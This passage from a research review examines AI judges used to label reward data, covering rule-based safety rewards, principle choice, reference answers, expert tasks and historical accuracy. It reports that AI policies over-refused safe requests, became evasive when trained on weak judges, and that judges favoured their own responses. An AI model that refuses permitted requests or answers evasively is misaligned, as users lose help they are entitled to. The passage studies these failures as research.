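Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tackled this problem at OpenAI by splitting safety rules into narrow yes-or-no statements. The statements include "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "provides at least part of what the user asked for". The judge gives the probability that each statement is true of a response, and the total reward is

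$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is usually the judge's probability that a statement is true of the response, and $w_i$ is that statement's weight. If the statement "the response criticises the user" has a weight of −2 and the judge gives it a probability of 90%, the response loses 1.8 points.

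The rules already determine which kind of response is best for each request. When the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, and both rank above compliance. A model wrote examples of each kind, and a program fitted the weights so that the better response in each pair scored at least one point higher. People labelled only 518 responses, and the researchers used these to improve the judge's prompts.

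Small judges often got even these narrow questions wrong. Average accuracy on the labelled responses was 44% for the smallest judge, 68% and 75% for two larger ones, and 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. Policies trained with different judges were about equally safe, but those trained with larger judges refused fewer safe requests. Policies trained with the smallest judges mainly learned to refuse. This is probably the clearest evidence that a weak judge can make a model harmless but can't also keep it useful.

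The researchers then compared policies trained with the largest judge to policies trained with human safety labels and policies trained with no safety data. Team members who knew the rules well rated the responses without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Safety training | Unsafe responses | Refusals of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 1.9% |
| Human labels | 0.0% | 15.3% |
| Yes-or-no rules | 2.7% | 3.0% |

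Mu and colleagues summarise this with an F1 score, which gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. The score was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for human labels. A developer who thinks one dangerous answer is worse than ten needless refusals would prefer the policy trained on human labels. On a separate set of unsafe requests from real users, that policy gave unsafe responses 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the policy trained with the rules.

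The first policy trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test. This was not the annotators' fault. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data came with an example of a bad refusal, so the reward model had little chance to learn that refusing could be wrong. The team added more refusals by hand before making the comparison. With rules, the judge penalises a needless refusal as soon as the policy produces one.

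Splitting a judgement into statements works only if someone can write the statements down, which Mu and colleagues expect to be harder for tasks such as writing a good essay. They suggest combining rules for requirements such as avoiding slang with human labels for qualities such as coherence.

### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues tried the opposite approach and asked the judge only which response was best for humanity. They worded this idea nine ways and had the judge label about 98,000 pairs of responses to questions about traits such as power-seeking.

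The general principle worked surprisingly well for ordinary harm. At 175 billion parameters, a reward model trained on labels generated with this principle was better than one trained on human labels at picking the less harmful response, although its training data did not target ordinary harm. It was slightly worse than a reward model trained with specific principles at recognising the subtle traits. It did worst on insisting on a personal identity, a trait with no obvious connection to the good of humanity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time.

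When the team added human helpfulness labels, the general principle also produced a policy nearly as harmless and helpful as one trained on Constitutional AI's original principles. Without those labels, the policy became evasive after about 250 training steps. Crowdworkers rated it lower for this, but a model trained to score harmfulness rated it the most harmless of all. So whether the general principle worked on its own depends on whether an evasive reply counts as good.

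The low rates of power-seeking statements are also hard to interpret. The policies trained on the general principle answered "No" to nearly every question about whether they would say something, including whether they would say that we should welcome immigrants. They may have learned to avoid stating any preference, not just a desire for power.

The judge has to decide what a general principle means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a model will interpret "good for humanity" using its training data, and so may favour the perspectives best represented there. The developer may not notice this before releasing the model. Specific principles give more control over particular harms, and Kundu and colleagues recommend using both kinds.

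Adding more principles doesn't necessarily help. In Constitutional AI, the number of principles had no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were, although using more seemed to make the answers more varied. *C3AI* (2025) started with 58 of Anthropic's principles and trained on only the 15 that a statistical method rated most informative. For obvious harm, the exact list may matter little because the judge can already recognize such harm fairly well.

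### When the rules differ from the judge's own

Alloula and colleagues found that current judges barely depend on the developer's rules. Removing the definition of safety from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than about 2 percentage points. This is convenient for developers who want the usual definition, but some may have good reasons to want a different one. A request about alcohol is unacceptable in some countries and ordinary in others, and a journalist may need accurate descriptions of violence that a general chatbot would avoid.

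To test whether judges could adapt, the researchers changed the rules in two ways. One set of rules counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. On the prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%.

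Misunderstanding alone does not explain the judges' verdicts. They changed more than twice as many verdicts when the researchers described the same categories as "1" and "2", without mentioning safety. Most also made no mistakes when ball sports were the only unsafe topic. But Claude models and a small Cohere model got 15% to 45% of verdicts wrong when they applied this rule to text that was harmful in the ordinary sense.

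A developer might want a judge to have some of this resistance to changing its standards, because if the prompt can easily change what a judge labels harmful, misleading text in the prompt can too. The drawback is that someone who writes special rules for a particular country or profession may get labels that follow the usual rules of the large AI companies instead. Measuring a judge's agreement with people on a standard test won't reveal this problem, because the judges that adapted best were not reliably the most accurate.

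Cultural differences also make it unclear whose labels should count as correct. Chehbouni and colleagues note that people often disagree about hate speech for good reasons, while AI judges tend to agree with one another. A dataset labelled by AI judges may therefore look more consistent than one labelled by people because it leaves out minority views.

The same problem affects the long documents that developers now write to describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's current constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discuss how to weigh competing considerations. The judge in Constitutional AI had to apply one sentence at a time, but a judge given a whole document has to find the relevant passages, decide which takes priority and then compare the responses.

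Smaller judges will probably be less accurate when they have to apply long, detailed instructions. Mu and colleagues observed that models were more accurate when answering narrow questions than when rating a response against a large set of rules. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, longer prompts with more guidance mainly helped models with at least 32 billion parameters, while most smaller models did better with simpler instructions.

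A larger judge may interpret the document correctly and still label by its built-in standard of safety. A developer who changes a clause can check for this by relabelling some pairs whose labels should change as a result. If the labels stay the same, the judge isn't applying the change.

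## Judging answers the judge could not give itself

A judge can sometimes rank answers to a question it would get wrong, but much less reliably than when it can answer the question itself. In the most direct test, GPT-4o's kappa with human markers was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and only 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. Giving it a correct reference answer raised kappa on the second group to 0.83. Expert questions are therefore harder to judge than obvious harm. A judge that would make a mistake on a tax return may well miss the same mistake in a response, whereas almost any judge can recognise shoplifting tips.

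The best reason for optimism is that checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Someone who could never have solved a sudoku can still check a completed one by going through its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. For example, anyone who can test one code on a three-digit lock can find the right code, but may need 1,000 tries. The P versus NP question, which remains open, is essentially whether there is always a way to avoid such a search.

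Questions about bare facts give the strongest reason to doubt that a judge can assess answers it could not give itself. If one response names Canberra as the capital of Australia and another names Sydney, a judge that has never come across the answer can't find it by reading more carefully. A completed sudoku, by contrast, contains everything needed to check it. Many real questions fall between these two cases. A judge can check the arithmetic in a tax calculation line by line, for example, but it has to know the tax thresholds already.

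*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes problems of computation, problems of fact and matters of taste. People can recognise that Shakespeare wrote well without being able to write like him, and a language model may prefer a stronger model's prose to its own. Nobody can measure taste objectively, so most of the evidence concerns maths and facts.

### The gap between generating and verifying

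*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy gained when a judge filters a model's answers. The model answers each question many times, the judge scores the answers, and the researchers keep those with high scores. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly a fraction *a* of the time, and the judge accepts a fraction *t* of the right answers and a fraction *u* of the wrong ones. For that question,

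$$\text{gap} = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,u} - a$$

If *a* is 0.4, *t* is 0.7 and *u* is 0.3, filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 61%, a gap of 21 points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gap by the room for improvement. In this example, the relative gap is 21 points out of a possible 60, or 35%.

In this formula, if the model never answers the question correctly, *a* is zero and so is the gap, no matter how good the judge is. When a model judges its own answers, a positive gap therefore shows that it can pick out its better attempts at questions it sometimes gets right, but not that it can judge other models' answers to questions it always gets wrong.

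Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question in two sets of maths problems, using models from 2023 and 2024 with no chat training. Small models such as Llama 2 7B had a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of judging, even though they could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before scoring. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model. When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for more capable judges and smaller when the model being judged was more capable. Most models gained nothing on information retrieval or on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities.

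*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested for a similar gap in much harder maths. Three models checked each step of their own solutions to open-ended problems, and human annotators graded the same steps. On nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right. The paper presents this as a hopeful sign that judges may not have to be as powerful as the models they check.

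That comparison is a weak test, because a model that approved every step without reading it would be right about all the correct steps and wrong about the others, making its two shares equal. Each model also checked only its own work, so the result is little evidence of how well a weaker judge would do on a stronger model's solutions.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

A model can recognise even a simple fact as correct before it can produce that fact itself. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight small open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then asked the models what cures the disease and, separately, whether a named candidate cures it. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and at some stages they verified well above chance while producing almost no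 correct answers.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models showed the same pattern with real facts from 2002 to 2024. They did best on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which many sources report, less well on basketball scores and worst on winning lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor verify facts with too little coverage. They could verify but not produce facts with somewhat more, and could do both when coverage was plentiful. So checking a fact does not always require being able to recall it, but the judge must have seen it often enough to recognise it.

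This is less useful when the wrong answer is plausible. "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana", and a policy's mistakes will usually be more like "London".

Recognition can also go out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer to open questions but still confirmed both the old and new answers. Such a judge may have little basis for preferring a current answer to an outdated one.

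### Questions the judge gets wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared judges on questions the judges could and could not answer. They took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and added 160 on business and finance, which took about an hour each to create. The questions range from the difference between a provision and a contingent liability to the yields on two bonds.

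Six models, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 responses, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. The team dropped the 13% without a clear verdict and built 604 pairs, each with one right and one wrong response to the same question. The table gives each judge's kappa with the analysts on these pairs. "Own" means the judge was given an answer it had written, and "human" means it was given one written by a person.

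| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

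If guessing is right half the time, a kappa of 0.78 means 89% agreement, and a kappa of 0.30 means 65%. GPT-4o therefore still did better than chance on questions it had got wrong, as expected if recognising a correct answer is a little easier than producing one. Phi-4 did no better than chance.

The difficulty of the questions seems to explain only a small part of the drop. The questions a judge gets wrong are presumably harder, which might make the responses harder for anyone to grade. But with a human reference, GPT-4o's kappa was only 0.09 lower on the questions it had got wrong, compared with 0.48 lower without one. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, may also contribute, because whenever the judge had got a question wrong, the pool included its own wrong response.

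Asking a judge to write its own answer first usually helps, but it can backfire on questions the judge can't answer. It raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions the model could answer and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others, although the margins of error on the last two figures are wide. An overall gain from this common technique can therefore hide worse judgments on the hardest questions.

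A weaker judge with a good reference can also beat a stronger judge without one. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references agreed with the analysts better than GPT-4o did with references written by a model. The advantage seems to come from questions the judges had answered incorrectly themselves. On those questions, agreement was 0.63 for Qwen with a human reference and 0.16 for GPT-4o with its own, though the two judges had not failed on the same questions. GPT-4o was ahead by 0.86 to 0.78 on questions each judge had answered correctly.

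The analysts saw the same human references as the judges, so any mistake in a reference could have misled both and raised their agreement. This probably had little effect, because the team checked the new references at least twice.

A developer could easily miss the problem because GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so its overall score as a judge mostly reflects questions it could answer itself. But in training, a policy often has the most to learn from the hard questions.

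### When a reference answer misleads

A reference answer helps only if it is right. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer has a sign error and gives the area as 0, but the correct area is 3.

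Wrong references led judges to reject correct responses, though judges occasionally detected the error and overruled the reference. References taken from unrelated questions did not have this effect. A slightly wrong reference can therefore be worse than none. Whether a reference is correct seems to matter much more than who wrote it, since human-checked GPT-4o answers worked nearly as well as human-written ones. A developer can thus have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them.

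More recent work suggests that giving judges an official answer can make the choice of judge almost irrelevant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that takes questions and official answers from existing sources and has a panel of models grade new responses. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores. Removing the detailed grading criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the answer as well made the grades unreliable and too generous, and the judge's level of effort began to matter again.

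References can also be incomplete. If the question is "Name a river in Germany" and the reference is "the Rhine", a judge that relies on the reference may reject "the Elbe". In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge that had only references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For 26 answers that human annotators considered correct but the references did not cover, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that saw relevant facts from a search gave 0.65 to 0.78. So a match with a reference is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

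### What else the judge needs to see

For many tasks, a judge needs to see the source material that the response draws on. A user asked a chatbot for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and the chatbot replied that its retrieved passages did not contain enough information. A judge shown only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge was also shown the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

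*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, changing only what they saw. On 1,100 claims about documents, the judges scored 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it, where guessing would give 50%. The worst judge with the document beat the best one without it by 19 points. A developer who gets poor labels may therefore need to give the judge more information rather than pay for a larger one.

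A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. The next table shows how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash found errors in news summaries and in answers to questions with one correct answer. Each figure is the average of its accuracy on right items and its accuracy on wrong items.

| What the judge saw besides the response | News summaries | Questions with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reference nor source | 57% | 65% |
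| Reference only | 55% | 92% |
| Source only | 77% | 85% |
| Reference and source | 62% | 90% |

The reference summary made judging worse because it was only one of many acceptable summaries. The judge may call a true sentence unsupported if the reference leaves it out. The judge flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70% when it also had the reference. It seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. On questions with one answer, the reference had an unfair advantage, since a correct response largely repeats the reference.

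Judges can check claims against a small, relevant part of the source. With only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the judge found 98% as many errors as with the whole source, but raised slightly more false alarms. Asking it to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint cut false alarms by about 14%. Relevance matters more than the amount of text, since showing the judge a document from a different question produced 69% more false alarms than showing it no document.

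Feedback from an uninformed judge can make responses worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their responses using feedback from a judge that could not see the user's instructions. The share of requirements that the responses met fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. Hiding only the specific requirements from the judge lowered the share nearly as much, so a judge that sees a user's request but not the developer's instructions could also give harmful feedback.

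The judges in these experiments were asked to find errors in single texts, so the effects may be larger or smaller when a judge compares two responses. The team wrote down 83 predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the thresholds they had set, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the theory that led to them.

### Judges that guess

Without a reference or source, a judge may fall back on its own guess at the answer. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it was given only the answer, but 54% when it was also given the question. The question contained no evidence about which answer was right. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it prompted the judge to guess the answer and use that guess as a reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

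If this is right, models that tend to guess when they do not know an answer could be especially poor at judging answers to unfamiliar questions. Current models differ greatly in how often they guess.

Even so, a model that readily admits ignorance when asked a question may still choose confidently between two responses, particularly if the prompt allows only A or B. Kumar and colleagues' result makes a connection between the two behaviors plausible, but they did not compare judges that often guess with judges that rarely do.

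### Expert work

Expert tasks often require professional judgement as well as specialist knowledge, so a short reference answer may not settle which response is better. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM judge from 2024 agreed with experts on which response was better overall 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health. Experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time.

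The earlier formula for independent mistakes can convert these agreement rates into rough estimates of accuracy. With two options and no ties, experts who agree with each other 75% of the time would each be right about 85% of the time, and the judge would be right about 75% of the time. In mental health, the figures would be about 83% and 71%. The judge would then trail the experts by more than the raw agreement rates suggest.

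In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. When another language model graded their work, its grades differed substantially from the human assessments.

Stronger judges did not clearly solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 analysed 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared its analyses with the court's own and rated how comprehensive each step was. The AI judges agreed with one another far more than the students did, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected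 measure of agreement) of 0.41 against 0.09. But their correlations with the students' average rating were only 0.16 to 0.33.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not valid. The evidence that they were not valid is weaker than it looks, because the students' ratings they were compared with were so noisy. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student's rating, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is then about two thirds of the maximum. The students' alpha was low partly because nearly all their ratings were near the top of the scale, and they were within one point of each other 87% of the time. All three judges also ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order as the students.

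A much larger study, on business decisions, is more encouraging. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own work, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. They then spent more than 4,000 hours grading responses from six models. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 57% of the tasks, while experts solved 92% of a smaller sample. The judge was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was not one of the six and would probably have failed many of the tasks itself.

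The judge's rankings of the responses nevertheless agreed with individual experts' rankings more than the experts' rankings agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.47 to 0.51 between the judge and individual experts, and 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. Arnal and colleagues dismiss this as an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the judge gave Fable 5 an average of 4.54 and Mistral Large 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04.

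That objection is not fully convincing, because exaggerating the differences between scores doesn't change their order. It would make soft labels overconfident but leave hard labels unchanged. A better reason for caution is that the responses came from six models of very different quality, and a general sense of which model is stronger doesn't help a judge label a training pair when both responses come from the same policy.

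Narrow questions and good evidence seem to help in expert work too. In *VADE* (2026), a judge graded 60 finance and law answers using a reference analysis and supporting evidence. One reviewer from each field graded the same answers with the same material. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of 632 individual items (kappa 0.77), but on only 81.7% of verdicts on whole answers (kappa 0.63). An answer had to pass all of its items, about ten on average, so a single disagreement could reverse the verdict. The study had only one reviewer in each field, so it can't show whether two experts would have agreed with each other more often.

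## Judging historical accuracy

AI judges can probably catch errors about well-documented events. They are less dependable when they check a response against historical sources, and there is little reason to trust their labels on questions that divide historians. The evidence is thin, because only a few studies have compared AI judges with people on history, mostly on 60 items or fewer. None of these studies trained a model on the judge's labels. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences and humanities, found no reasoning model built for history.

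"Historical accuracy" also covers three different tasks, which can give three different labels for the same pair of responses. Suppose a user asks how the First World War began and attaches a page from a diplomat's memoirs that dates the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to 28 July 1914 and blames all the great powers for the war. Response A says that Gavrilo Princip shot the archduke on 28 June 1914 and that Germany was mainly to blame for the war. Response B gives the date as 28 July and blames all the great powers equally.

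A developer who asks only for "the more historically accurate response" leaves the judge to choose between three tasks. If the judge checks a settled fact, A wins, because the shooting took place on 28 June. If it compares each response with the memoirs, B wins, because it reports them faithfully, including their mistake. If it weighs the two views on who was to blame, neither response wins on its conclusion alone, because historians still disagree.

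### What models know about history

Without a source, a judge can reject the July date only if it knows the right one or recognises it. Models' knowledge of less familiar history was poor in 2024. *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with questions from a database of about 36,000 facts on more than 600 past societies. Each question asked whether something, such as writing, was present or absent in a society at a given time, and whether the evidence was direct or historians had inferred it. The models scored between 33.6% and 46%, where guessing would give 25%.

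When models only had to choose between present and absent, without telling direct evidence from inference, the best one scored 63%, where guessing would give 50%. That is 26% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 28% for the best model on the full test, so telling direct evidence from inference was not the main difficulty.

Scores also varied by region and period. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model on the full test, scored 49% on Latin America, 44% on Europe, 43% on Sub-Saharan Africa and 38% on Oceania. It scored 55% on the years from 8000 to 6000 BCE but 39% on the years since 1500, perhaps because recent societies are more complicated to describe.

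In July 2026, Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* results page still listed only the same seven older models, so it can't show how much current models have improved.

Newer models do very well on school history exams. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams from 2023 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average for human candidates was 44.1%. The exams and official answers are online, so the models may have seen them in training.

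The top two models scored about the same on Polish and world history, but the other six scored 2 to 11 points lower on Polish history. Grok 4, for example, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. A judge can therefore have a high overall score but weaker knowledge of a particular country.

Research-level history is still much harder for models. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), historians wrote 400 questions, with 10,891 marking criteria, about the examinations that selected China's imperial officials for some 1,300 years. On the three types of question about terms, facts and historical reasoning, none of 18 models reached 30 out of 100 with the standard prompt. The best score with any prompt was 36.

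The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Turning on reasoning made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro scored 26.7 with or without it, and GPT-5.2 rose only from 11.1 to 14.1. This suggests that the models mostly lacked knowledge of the subject.

A current AI judge would almost certainly catch a wrong date for the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, but it might well miss an equally simple mistake about how Qing officials searched exam candidates for hidden notes.

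### Comparing a response with a trusted account

A developer can fill gaps in a judge's knowledge by giving it a trusted account, as reference answers do on other expert questions. *Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to politically charged history. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, though seven countries account for 84% of the events. Each event has a factual summary and a summary of a documented distortion. For China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, for example, the distortion is the official claim that it was a "self-defensive counterattack".

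The researchers placed every event in 11 settings, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Five models answered the resulting 5,500 prompts. Three AI judges (GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 27B) then passed or failed each response, and the majority vote determined the final grade.

The judges gave failing grades to between 11% and 32% of responses, depending on the model. Most of the failed responses left out or softened the worst of what happened, or treated the two accounts as equally valid. Few endorsed the distortion outright. A response might, for instance, use the phrase "agricultural difficulties" for a famine that a government had engineered. Every statement in such a response may be true, so a judge that looks only for false statements will miss the problem.

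To check the judges, five people rated 30 of the responses, and the judges' majority matched the human majority 86.2% of the time. That percentage corresponds to 25 out of 29, so one response seems to be missing from the count. With so few responses, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 95%.

Ortu and colleagues argue that the judges did at least as well as people. On a chance-corrected scale, the judges' agreement with the majority of five human raters was 0.724, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.560. But a majority is easier to agree with than an individual, as the MT-Bench study showed. If the raters made independent mistakes and about half the responses deserved to fail, the raters' agreement implies that each was right about 87% of the time. A sixth, equally accurate person would then have matched the majority about 86% of the time, which is about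 0.72 on the same scale. The judges therefore look about as good as one more human rater, but no better.

The raters were also graduate students in language technology, not historians, and no historian helped write the summaries. Both the raters and the judges saw the two summaries, one labeled true and the other false. The 86.2% therefore measures how well the judges compared a response with two given accounts, and provides very little evidence of whether they could identify what had happened without those accounts. In the Sarajevo example, it would be like telling the judge that the June date is right and the July date is wrong before asking it to choose.

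Even when given both accounts, the judges often disagreed. Qwen3 marked 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses as failures, GPT-5-nano marked 17% and Gemma 3 marked 28%. But all three judges agreed on which of the five models was best and which was worst.

The judges agreed on 77.7% of all responses. Ortu and colleagues report this as 0.656 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that gives higher scores than Cohen's kappa when one verdict is much more common. Here one verdict made up about 77.6% of all verdicts, so kappa would be only about 0.36.

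The judges' instructions would create a systematic error if a developer used the verdicts for training. Under these instructions, a judge should fail a response for understating the number of casualties, but not for overstating it. If the factual summary gives a death toll in the hundreds, a response that puts it in the thousands can pass. This makes sense for detecting attempts to play down atrocities, but training a policy on these verdicts would not penalize exaggeration.

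A judge must also decide what to do when the user asks for the distorted version. When the prompts asked for it, the judges failed 81% to 97% of responses, because the models usually complied and the HistoricalMisinfo instructions put accuracy above compliance. If a developer instead tells a judge to reward helpfulness, it might label the distorted account as better.

### Checking answers against original documents

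Much of a historian's work is picking out what matters, and in a summary that work is already done. Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026), in *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, gave a judge the original documents instead. Their questions concern French parliamentary debates from 1887 and the reports on them in two newspapers, one monarchist and one socialist. A historian read 50 answers written by a language model and marked 20 correct and 30 incorrect. The judge then marked the same answers twice, once with the source passages and once with a reference answer written by a language model.

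| What the judge saw | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Agreement with the historian | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source passages | 20 of 20 | 16 of 30 | 68% | 0.41 |
| Reference answer | 10 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 68% | 0.31 |

With the passages, the judge accepted every correct answer but also more than half of the incorrect ones. With the reference answer, it was much stricter and rejected half of the correct answers. Overall agreement was identical, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed that the two judges make opposite mistakes.

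When the judge had the passages, it accepted 36 answers, but the historian had marked only 20 of them as correct. This contradicts Pellet and colleagues' description of the judge as highly reliable when it calls an answer correct. The judge's rejections were much more trustworthy, since the historian had also marked all 14 answers it rejected as incorrect.

The judge may have been so lenient because it was asked whether an answer was consistent with the passages, and an incomplete answer can be. If someone asks how the two newspapers differed over military service, an accurate account of only one newspaper contradicts nothing in the passages. When the researchers allowed only two verdicts, they counted partly correct answers as incorrect, which would explain some of the 16 mistakes.

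One way to turn these verdicts into preference labels is to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, prefer the one the judge accepts, and toss a coin when both get the same verdict. At the rates in the table, the judge would pick the correct answer in about 73% of pairs with the passages and about 65% with the reference. With the passages, it would never reject the correct answer and accept the incorrect one, but a coin toss would decide more than half of the pairs. These are rough estimates from 50 answers that one historian marked. A judge that saw both answers together might do better.

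Detailed marking criteria may help more than the raw documents. Before running their test on imperial examinations, Gao, Wang and colleagues compared six possible judges with historians on 50 answers, using the historians' criteria. The best judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave verdicts that had an average correlation of 0.77 with the historians'. It scored only 27 out of 100 when it answered the questions itself, so it was mostly judging answers that it could not have written. The 0.77 is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same 50 answers to pick the best judge.

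The criteria made this possible, but they took a lot of work to write. Each question needed about 27 of them, and at least two historians reviewed every question. The researchers tried using language models to help write the reference answers, but the models misinterpreted old terms and the omitted subjects of classical Chinese sentences, so the historians wrote every sentence themselves.

Judges may also take what a document says at face value. One question in the Polish exam asked which of three documents came first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, got it wrong in all three attempts, while both Gemini models always got it right. On a similar question, Trzoss and colleagues found that most models worked out the order from the events the texts described and ignored who had written them and when. A judge with this habit could treat the July date in the diplomat's memoirs as an established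 fact about 1914 rather than as the diplomat's claim.

### When historians disagree

Sources and criteria help less when historians disagree about what the sources mean, which can happen even with numbers. Hauser and colleagues note that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population range from 50 million to over 150 million, so a reference answer that gives a single figure would be incomplete.

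*Selective Reception* (Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on interpretation. It studies Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century rabbi in Spain whose Bible commentary hints at mystical teachings. Later commentators tried to explain these hints. The researchers had language models turn 385 passages from Nachmanides and these later works into networks of concepts, joined by relations such as "symbolises" or "corresponds to". AI judges then checked whether the text supported each relation.

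Two scholars of the tradition independently checked 147 of the relations, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.18). They could disagree, for example, over whether a commentator had identified a divine attribute with a particular divine power or had only associated the two. Historians disagree about who caused the First World War partly for a similar reason. A historian may accept that Germany made war more likely but not that Germany caused it.

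On the 60 relations where the scholars agreed, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.35 with their shared verdicts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.04, hardly better than chance. These should have been the clearer cases, so ambiguity is a poor explanation for the low scores. But kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, and 60 relations are too few for a precise estimate.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on JudgeBench, so its score here suggests that skill at finding errors in maths and code doesn't carry over to medieval commentary. Gemini was also the judge for all the accuracy scores in the study, so Miller and colleagues use those scores only to compare models. They warn that the judge's mistakes may not affect every model equally.

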